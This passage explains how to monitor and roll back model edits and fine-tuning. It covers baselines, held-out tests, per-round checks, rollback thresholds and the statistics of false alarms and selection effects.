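Editors could test the whole model after every batch of edits. If a batch does too much damage, they can subtract its weight change and try again with fewer edits or a stronger penalty on disturbing old facts. They need to undo the newest batch first, because each calculation depends on the ones before it. If the method stores a record of earlier keys, they must also restore that record to its state before the batch, or the program will keep protecting the removed edits.

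### A monitoring procedure

Much the same procedure works for retraining, fine-tuning and editing:

1. **Record a baseline.** Before the first change, save the weights and the model's answers to a fixed set of tests. Include abilities, facts, refusals, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and some rare cases. For rare cases, write prompts that call for them, because general sampling is inefficient. It takes about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs 1% of the time.
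2. **Hold some properties out.** Choose tests that play no part in the loss, the filter or the choice of settings. A score that the process optimises will tend to rise whether or not the model has improved in other ways.
3. **Check every round.** Compare each version with the baseline as well as with the version before it, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. If there is a checker, measure how often it accepts right and wrong answers, separately for each group of outputs that matters.
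4. **Set a rollback threshold in advance.** If the loss exceeds it, return to the last version that passed.

The threshold has to allow for chance. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, about 3.6% of answers changed in each direction after light fine-tuning. At that rate, the difference between two versions' scores on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so a 2-point drop is probably real. With 200 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points, and chance could easily produce the same drop. Even with 1,000 questions, a developer who tracks ten properties for ten rounds should expect about one false alarm at this threshold. Repeating the failed test with new questions before rolling back would catch most false alarms.

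Rollbacks also select for versions that score well on the held-out tests, so after many rounds the surviving version will look slightly better on those tests than it really is. To check for this, a developer can reserve another set of questions for the final version. Repeating the same step after a rollback would probably cause the same loss, so the developer should first change something, such as the learning rate, the replay data or the checker.
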